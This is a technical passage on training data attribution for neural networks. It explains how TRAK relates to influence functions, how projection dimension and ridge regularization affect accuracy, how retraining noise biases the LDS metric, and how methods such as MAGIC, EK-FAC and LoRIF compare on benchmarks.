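The leverage term probably makes no difference because it changes most scores by a similar factor. Leverages add up to k, the number of dimensions, so with 2,000 dimensions and 10,000 training images they average 0.2. The harm from R is harder to explain, since R belongs in the formula. It may be because a trained network is nearly certain about most of its training images. Their weights p(1 − p) are then close to zero, so the matrix depends mostly on the few images the network is less certain about.

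On CIFAR-2, increasing the number of models from 1 to 100 raised the LDS from 0.096 to about 0.5. Each model also has to be processed separately, with the results combined only at the end. When Park and colleagues instead computed scores from the average of the models' kernels, the LDS was only 0.120.

Using the whole network's gradients also matters. With 100 models, restricting the gradients to the last layer reduced the LDS from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2 and from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10.

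Training takes most of the compute an ensemble needs, and one of two ways to reduce it is to stop training early. On CIFAR-10, 100 models gave an LDS of 0.100 after one epoch, or pass through the data, 0.265 after 10 epochs, and 0.308 after 25.

The other is to take several checkpoints from each training run. A hundred checkpoints from 100 separate runs gave an LDS of 0.355, while the same number from five runs gave a slightly lower 0.329 with a twentieth of the training. The best stopping point varies between tasks, though. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which checkpoints from epoch 5 were the best choice for a small network on handwritten digits but performed poorly for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2.

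### TRAK as an influence function

Park and colleagues remark that their single-model estimator can also be derived as an influence function with a Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian. Since the loss is log(1 + exp(−f)), its gradient on example i is −(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ. Substituting this into the influence function formula gives

∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

The two minus signs cancel, so TRAK's scores have the right sign even though the paper's formula for influence functions is missing a minus sign. The Gauss–Newton approximation replaces H with a sum of the matrices gⱼgⱼᵀ, each weighted by pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). Projecting the gradients then gives the unsimplified form of TRAK's third step.

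Without R, the match is not exact, because TRAK gives every training example a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues instead relate TRAK to an influence function based on the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ over the training set. That matrix weights each gⱼgⱼᵀ by (1 − pⱼ)². The three versions differ only in how much the model's confidence in an example affects its weight.

TRAK therefore differs from influence functions more in how it is computed and what it averages than in its basic formula. Others had already used Gauss–Newton matrices for attribution. Projection makes it practical to include gradients from the whole network. TRAK also estimates a different quantity, because it averages over models trained on random subsets, as datamodels do, while an influence function describes one trained model. The rise in LDS from 0.096 to about 0.5 suggests that this averaging accounts for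 much of TRAK's accuracy. Each model's contribution is still a local estimate, and Bae and colleagues found that such estimates can differ widely from the effect of retraining from scratch.

### How many dimensions to keep

On CIFAR-2, accuracy first rose with the number of dimensions k and then fell, even though more dimensions preserve dot products better. The best k was larger for larger ensembles. Park and colleagues suggest that a small k acts as regularization, which keeps the estimate from depending on poorly determined directions. They considered further regularization unnecessary.

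An extreme case shows what can go wrong without it. If k equals n and the projected gradients are linearly independent, Φ is a square invertible matrix and Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ is the identity. Each training example then has a score of zero for every training target except itself. When k is a little smaller, ΦᵀΦ can still have some very small eigenvalues, so its inverse has very large ones.

The usual remedy is to add a ridge term, replacing ΦᵀΦ with ΦᵀΦ + λI. Wang and colleagues varied λ and k together and found that TRAK did badly at k = 8,192 only when λ was too small. With a well-chosen λ, more dimensions gave a higher LDS. So the original decline came from too little regularization, which fits Park and colleagues' explanation of why a small k helped.

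Later work on generative models also found λ important. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) tested TRAK and a variant called D-TRAK on image generators and found that the LDS depended strongly on λ and hardly at all on k. *ARIA* (2026), a study of attribution for music, reports a case where adding a ridge term with any λ from 0.01 to 100 raised TRAK's average score on its test from −5.52 to about 1.3. In another case from the same study, a ridge term lowered the score from −3.67 to −9.98.

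Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* why preserving dot products does not justify projecting before inverting a matrix. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers a fixed list of vectors, such as the training gradients, but the inverse also depends on combinations of them. Let F be the matrix to be inverted, such as the empirical Fisher matrix. If the projection dimension k is smaller than the rank of F, some non-zero combination v of the training gradients projects to zero. Its true score with itself, vᵀF⁻¹v, is positive (using a generalized inverse if F is singular), but its score after projection is zero. No bound below 100% on the relative error can therefore hold for all combinations of the training gradients.

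Without a ridge term, k must therefore be at least the rank of F to guarantee accurate scores. In a network with more parameters than training examples, that rank is usually close to n. TRAK used 20,000 dimensions for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, far fewer than this requires. But failing to preserve the exact unregularized scores matters little, because the square-matrix case shows that they would not be very useful there.

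With a ridge term, the required k depends on the effective dimension of F instead of its rank. If F has eigenvalues μⱼ, the effective dimension is

d_λ = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ).

Each eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to the effective dimension d_λ, and each one far below λ adds almost 0. With eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01 and λ = 1, the effective dimension is 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.5, while the rank is 3. Hu and colleagues prove that a projection dimension k of order d_λ/ε² is enough to keep the error in every score below ε times √(gᵀF⁻¹g · g′ᵀF⁻¹g′), where g and g′ are the gradients of the training example and the target. They also show that Gaussian projections cannot do better in the worst case. Because the bound does not shrink with the score, small scores can have large relative errors.

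This guarantee applies only to targets whose gradients are linear combinations of training gradients, and a new test example's gradient may not be one. The part of the test gradient outside the span of the training gradients doesn't affect the true score, but random projection mixes it with the rest, adding an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three models with 5,000 training examples each, including a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. The projection error began to fall once k was about as large as d_λ, but the λ that gave the smallest projection error did not give the highest LDS. A large λ makes the scores easy to preserve partly by removing curvature information that helps predict retraining. Hu and colleagues recommend choosing the λ that gives the best LDS with a large k, then setting k to 10 to 100 times d_λ.

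Choosing λ by LDS requires retraining models on many subsets, which TRAK was meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose λ without retraining, which worked for several kinds of influence function in their tests.

### How errors build up

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares TRAK's scores with the true effect of deleting an example and retraining. Its main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, independent data without extreme values, and a loss with a unique, well-behaved minimum. Networks with one hidden layer can meet the conditions on the model, but large networks usually have more parameters than examples. The paper offers only a preliminary analysis of that case, using a ridge term.

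At one extreme, the target is the deleted training example itself, and deletion has an effect of order ‖β*‖²/n, where β* is the vector of true parameters behind the data. At the other extreme, the target is independent of the training data, and the effect is at most about ‖β*‖/n. Since ‖β*‖ is large in the setting studied, the first effect is much larger than the second.

In both cases, linearization causes an error as large as the effect itself, so the scores are poor estimates of the effect's size. Large effects still get much larger scores than small ones. The one-step deletion formula adds very little further error.

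Projection is a bigger problem because it shrinks the large effects more than the small ones, multiplying the large ones by about k/d and the small ones by about √(k/d). To keep them apart, k must be much larger than d/‖β*‖². If whole scores are averaged over M independent models and projections, only Mk has to be that large. TRAK instead averages the two factors separately, which adds a bias that does not vanish as M grows, but Tong and colleagues find that the large and small effects still stay apart.

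They illustrate this by simulating a three-class problem with 200 parameters. They measure the separation by dividing the 5th percentile of the large effects by the 95th percentile of the small ones. A ratio above 1 means that the two groups barely overlap.

| Scores | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effect of deletion | 1.66 |
| After linearization | 1.49 |
| After the deletion formula | 1.49 |
| After projection to k = 150 | 1.42 |
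| k = 100 | 1.11 |
| k = 50 | 0.89 |
| k = 20 | 0.42 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can pick out the most influential examples but does not preserve their exact ranking. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern: linearization kept much of the order, and small projections weakened it. This is fairly reassuring for someone using TRAK to find a few important training examples, but close scores are weak evidence of which example matters more. The theory does not directly predict TRAK's LDS, because LDS depends on sums of scores over large subsets, and errors in individual scores can partly cancel in those sums. It also does not give a usable value of k for a real network, because nobody knows ‖β*‖.

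## How TRAK compares with other methods, and how reliable the comparison is

In 2023, Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels and older methods. They drew 100 random halves of each training set, trained five models on each half, and averaged the five models' outputs. They then computed each method's LDS against those averages, using 2,000 targets for most methods but only 50 to 100 for influence functions, which were much slower to compute.

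### The 2023 results

| Task | Method | Models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| QNLI | TracIn | 1 | 284 | 0.077 |
| QNLI | Influence functions | 1 | 18,000 | 0.114 |
| QNLI | Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |

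The times are for one graphics processor and include training the models. Those for influence functions are extrapolations to the full test set.

Datamodels can reach a higher LDS than TRAK when given more computation, so the table shows that TRAK needs much less computation for a given LDS, not that it is more accurate. The two methods also score individual images quite differently. Among the CIFAR-10 training images with non-zero datamodel weights, TRAK scores from 100 models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with those weights. The correlations for TracIn and influence functions were much lower, at 0.00 and 0.03.

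The influence functions in this comparison used only the network's last layer, because adding layers made the solver diverge or run out of memory. Restricting TRAK to the last layer sharply lowered its LDS too, on both CIFAR-10 and QNLI. On QNLI with 100 models, the LDS fell from 0.589 to 0.195, about the same as the 0.19 that Park and colleagues give for influence functions. Much of TRAK's lead therefore came from using the whole network's gradients, and the table is weak evidence of how well influence functions would do if they used them too.

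Park and colleagues also designed TRAK with the LDS in mind. They removed a nonlinear function from the end of the QNLI model because outputs that level off lower the LDS. Removing the selected training data and retraining is a useful check because it measures something TRAK was not tuned for.

### Removing the data that TRAK selects

One such test used the image–caption model CLIP. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, Park and colleagues removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained the model ten times. They then measured how far the similarity between the model's representations of the image and the caption fell, as a fraction of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity across the dataset.

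Removing the examples TRAK selected lowered the similarity by 0.36. Removing the pair's 400 nearest neighbours (the examples CLIP represented as most similar to it) lowered the similarity by 0.11, and removing the examples TracIn selected had no significant effect. In one case, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear that TRAK scored as harmful to the match. TRAK also did as well as datamodels at finding brittle predictions on CIFAR-10, using 100 models instead of 50,000.

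The other removal test concerned facts in a language model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million encyclopedia passages from the FTRACE-TREX benchmark, which labels each passage with the facts it states. For each fact the model had learned in fine-tuning, the attribution method had to rank the passages stating it above 300 others. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct passage always comes first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked correct passage always comes second.

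TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09, but BM25, a standard text-search method based on shared words, scored 0.77. Park and colleagues then chose 50 facts that the fine-tuned model answered correctly, removed passages, and fine-tuned again:

| Passages removed | Number | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 500 per fact by TRAK | 17,914 | 34% |
| Top 500 per fact by BM25 | 18,146 | 10% |
| All passages labelled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

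The TRAK and BM25 groups are almost equal in size. The labelled group is smaller, so its comparison with TRAK is less even.

The model still answered most of the questions without any passage labelled as stating the facts. A passage can support an answer without causing the model to give it, and the model can learn the answer from passages that don't state it. For example, it could work out which country has the largest pyramid from one passage that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. It could also learn from "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" how to form the word "Korean". Park and colleagues suggest both explanations, along with errors in the labels, but did not test which accounts for the result.

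Text search is therefore the better choice for finding a citation for a model's answer, and it requires no information about the model. Finding the training data that made the model give that answer requires a method that depends on the model, and TRAK did much better than text search at this task.

### How retraining noise lowers the LDS

Even a perfect method cannot reach an LDS of 1 if the retrained outputs are noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates the size of this effect. For a given target, let F(S) be the average output of models trained on subset S. One training run gives F(S) + ε, where ε is retraining noise with an average of zero.

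Averaging R runs on each subset leaves the covariance between predictions and outputs unchanged, but the variance of the outputs is σ_F² + σ_ε²/R instead of σ_F². If ρ is the correlation with the noise-free averages, the observed correlation is therefore

ρ / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ_ε²/σ_F².

The ratio λ compares the variation between runs on the same subset with the variation between subsets. Its median across targets differs greatly between tasks:

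| Task | Median λ | Highest correlation, 1 run per subset | Highest correlation, 5 runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The formula applies to the ordinary Pearson correlation. For the rank correlation used in the LDS, the CIFAR-10 limit with five runs is slightly lower, about 0.75, if predictions and outputs jointly follow a normal distribution.

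Comparing raw LDS values across tasks is therefore misleading. TRAK scores 0.271 on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI, but dividing each score by its limit gives roughly 0.35 and 0.42, so noisier retraining on CIFAR-10 accounts for about half of the gap. Within one task, noise shrinks every method's correlation on a given target by the same factor, so it doesn't explain TRAK's lead over TracIn.

The usual remedy is to average more runs on each subset, but with a fixed number N of retrained models, this leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues train at least two models per subset and use the differences between them to estimate σ_ε². They subtract σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs before computing the correlation. As N grows, the error of this estimate of the correlation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Their bound for plain averaging shrinks only as 1/∛N, even with the best choice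 of R.

The same calculation can reproduce the standard LDS with five runs per subset, including the effect of noise, from only two runs per subset. Across the three tasks, this required two to five times fewer retrained models for the same accuracy. Converting the result to a rank correlation relies on the normal approximation. This approximation was not exact for QNLI or WikiText-2, but the average discrepancy stayed below 0.006 in all 220 settings tested.

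### Too few subsets and too small an ensemble

Using few subsets also biases the LDS. With M subsets, the expected score differs from the true rank correlation ρ by

3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1).

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation: the share of subset pairs that the predictions and outputs put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is usually closer to zero than ρ, so the LDS comes out too low. If ρ = 0.48 and τ = 0.33, the average score is about 0.44 with 10 subsets. With 100 subsets, as in the 2023 comparison, the bias is only about 0.004. Adding more targets does not remove this bias, because it affects every target in the same way.

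Vary and colleagues correct for this with a formula from 1948:

((M + 1) × LDS − 3τ)/(M − 2).

For TRAK on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Four subsets gave an error of 3.2% relative to the score from all 300. But those tests averaged the results of 40 training runs on each subset, so even four subsets required 160 retrained models.

Attribution scores are noisy, and a larger ensemble reduces the noise. The 2023 comparison of 20 TRAK models with one influence-function model therefore partly reflects ensemble size. Vary and colleagues estimate this noise from the disagreement between members of a small ensemble and use it to forecast the LDS of a larger one. Two members were usually enough to bring the forecast within 0.008 of the measured LDS. Single-model TRAK scores on CIFAR-10 were noisier, and the forecast needed five members.

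### Attributing one training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove retraining noise by changing what the method has to predict. They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that only the choice of training examples can change the output. For an ordinary prediction f̂ of a randomly trained model's output f, the expected squared error is

(f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

No attribution method can reduce the second term, which comes from the randomness of training. With a fixed run, this term is zero.

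Removing a photograph might lower a target's margin by 1 in one training run and raise it by 0.6 in another. A datamodel should estimate the average effect over the two runs, which is −0.2. That average is useful for deciding whether to include the photograph in future training, but an engineer investigating the first model needs the −1. A perfect method for single runs could also supply the average if it were repeated over many runs, whereas a method that only predicts the average cannot recover the effect in one run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues try to predict the whole distribution of outputs.

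MAGIC gives each training example a weight of 1 and computes the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight. It works backwards from the end of training. At each step, it adds the direct effect of the example weights in that step's batch, then calculates how the output depends on the model's state one step earlier. Storing every state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the rest.

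The result is an influence function computed by exact unrolled differentiation, without an inverse Hessian. Predicting the effect of removing training examples still relies on a linear approximation in the weights given to those examples.

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and with EK-FAC, a more accurate way of computing ordinary influence functions. When they dropped random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the other two methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, while those of the other two needed rescaling. Its LDS fell when they removed as much as 20% of the data, where the linear approximation is less accurate.

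These scores are not comparable with those from 2023, which came from random halves of the data and averages of five runs. The fixed run also puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because TRAK averages over models, while the test measures how well a method predicts one particular model. Even a perfect predictor of average behaviour could score below 1. The near-perfect results show that, for small removals, most of the error in existing methods comes from how they approximate the influence function and from averaging over runs, and very little comes from adding up individual effects.

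MAGIC's main drawback is that each target needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. One CIFAR-10 target took about 15 minutes, so 10,000 test images would take about 2,500 hours. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single target, but their total running time stays roughly constant as the number of targets grows.

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth in this sense. One fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

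### EK-FAC, SOURCE and Bergson

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compares MAGIC with three methods that need less compute, using a version of the GPT-2 experiment from the MAGIC paper. Bergson is an open-source attribution library from the research group EleutherAI.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces each layer's part of the Gauss–Newton matrix with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the eigenvalues of the result. This makes the inverse practical to compute with full-length gradients, whereas TRAK shortens them.

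SOURCE is a compromise between EK-FAC and MAGIC. It divides training into a few segments, treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, and follows an example's effect from one segment to the next. TrackStar uses projected gradients and can handle very large training sets.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

The results come from 50 targets and 400 retrained models. Methods that follow the actual training run more closely are more accurate, and Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from during training, which developers of open models often do not release. Bergson also supports TRAK, but the comparison leaves TRAK out, so these results do not show whether it is more accurate than EK-FAC or SOURCE.

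Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on 130 million tokens that included text about hazardous biology. They combined a set of biosecurity questions into one target, so they did not need a separate pass for each question. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when random tokens were removed.

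### Larger language models and the tail-patch score

Storing gradients for repeated use on large models is a problem even after projection. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) builds on LoGRA, a successor to TRAK that projects each layer's gradient matrix from both sides and so needs much smaller random matrices. LoRIF stores each projected gradient as the product of two thin matrices. It also approximates the inverse curvature matrix using only its most important directions. The space saved can be used for a larger projection, which improves accuracy.

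Li and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on the larger text collection WikiText-103:

| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time for 487 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient dot products | 0.058 | 575 | 210 seconds |

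EK-FAC was the most accurate, but it doesn't store training gradients, so it has to recompute them for each new batch of targets. The times exclude preparation, which took about six hours for this version of LoRIF and 37 minutes for LoGRA. A much smaller version of LoRIF reached an LDS of 0.207 with 16.6 GiB, close to the 0.214 that LoGRA reached with 144 GiB.

EK-FAC scored 0.394 here, 0.257 in Bergson and 0.464 in the experiment by Vary and colleagues, all with GPT-2 and Wikipedia text. Vary and colleagues averaged EK-FAC scores from ten models, and the three experiments also used different training and retraining procedures. Comparing methods using scores from different papers could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

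Li and colleagues could not feasibly compute the LDS for the two larger models in their study, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, so they used a tail-patch score instead. They took the highest-scoring training examples for a target, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much the probability of the target text rose. The average rise was 0.986% for LoRIF and 0.546% for LoGRA on the 7B model, and 0.391% and 0.177% on the 70B model.

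On GPT-2 small, methods with a higher LDS generally had a higher tail-patch score too, except for one that compares the model's internal representations instead of gradients. This is unsurprising, because the effect of one small gradient step depends largely on a gradient dot product, as in TracIn. The tail-patch test therefore favours gradient-based methods, although plain dot products still scored below LoGRA on the 7B model. The test also checks only the top-ranked examples, and it measures the effect of training on an example again rather than leaving it out.

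Further training the finished model can be a sensible reference when retraining from scratch is impossible. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose using it, with adjustments and averaging over runs, when only the finished model is available. They treat attribution in this case as measuring how sensitive that model is to each training example. A tail-patch score roughly measures this sensitivity, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would have learned without the data.
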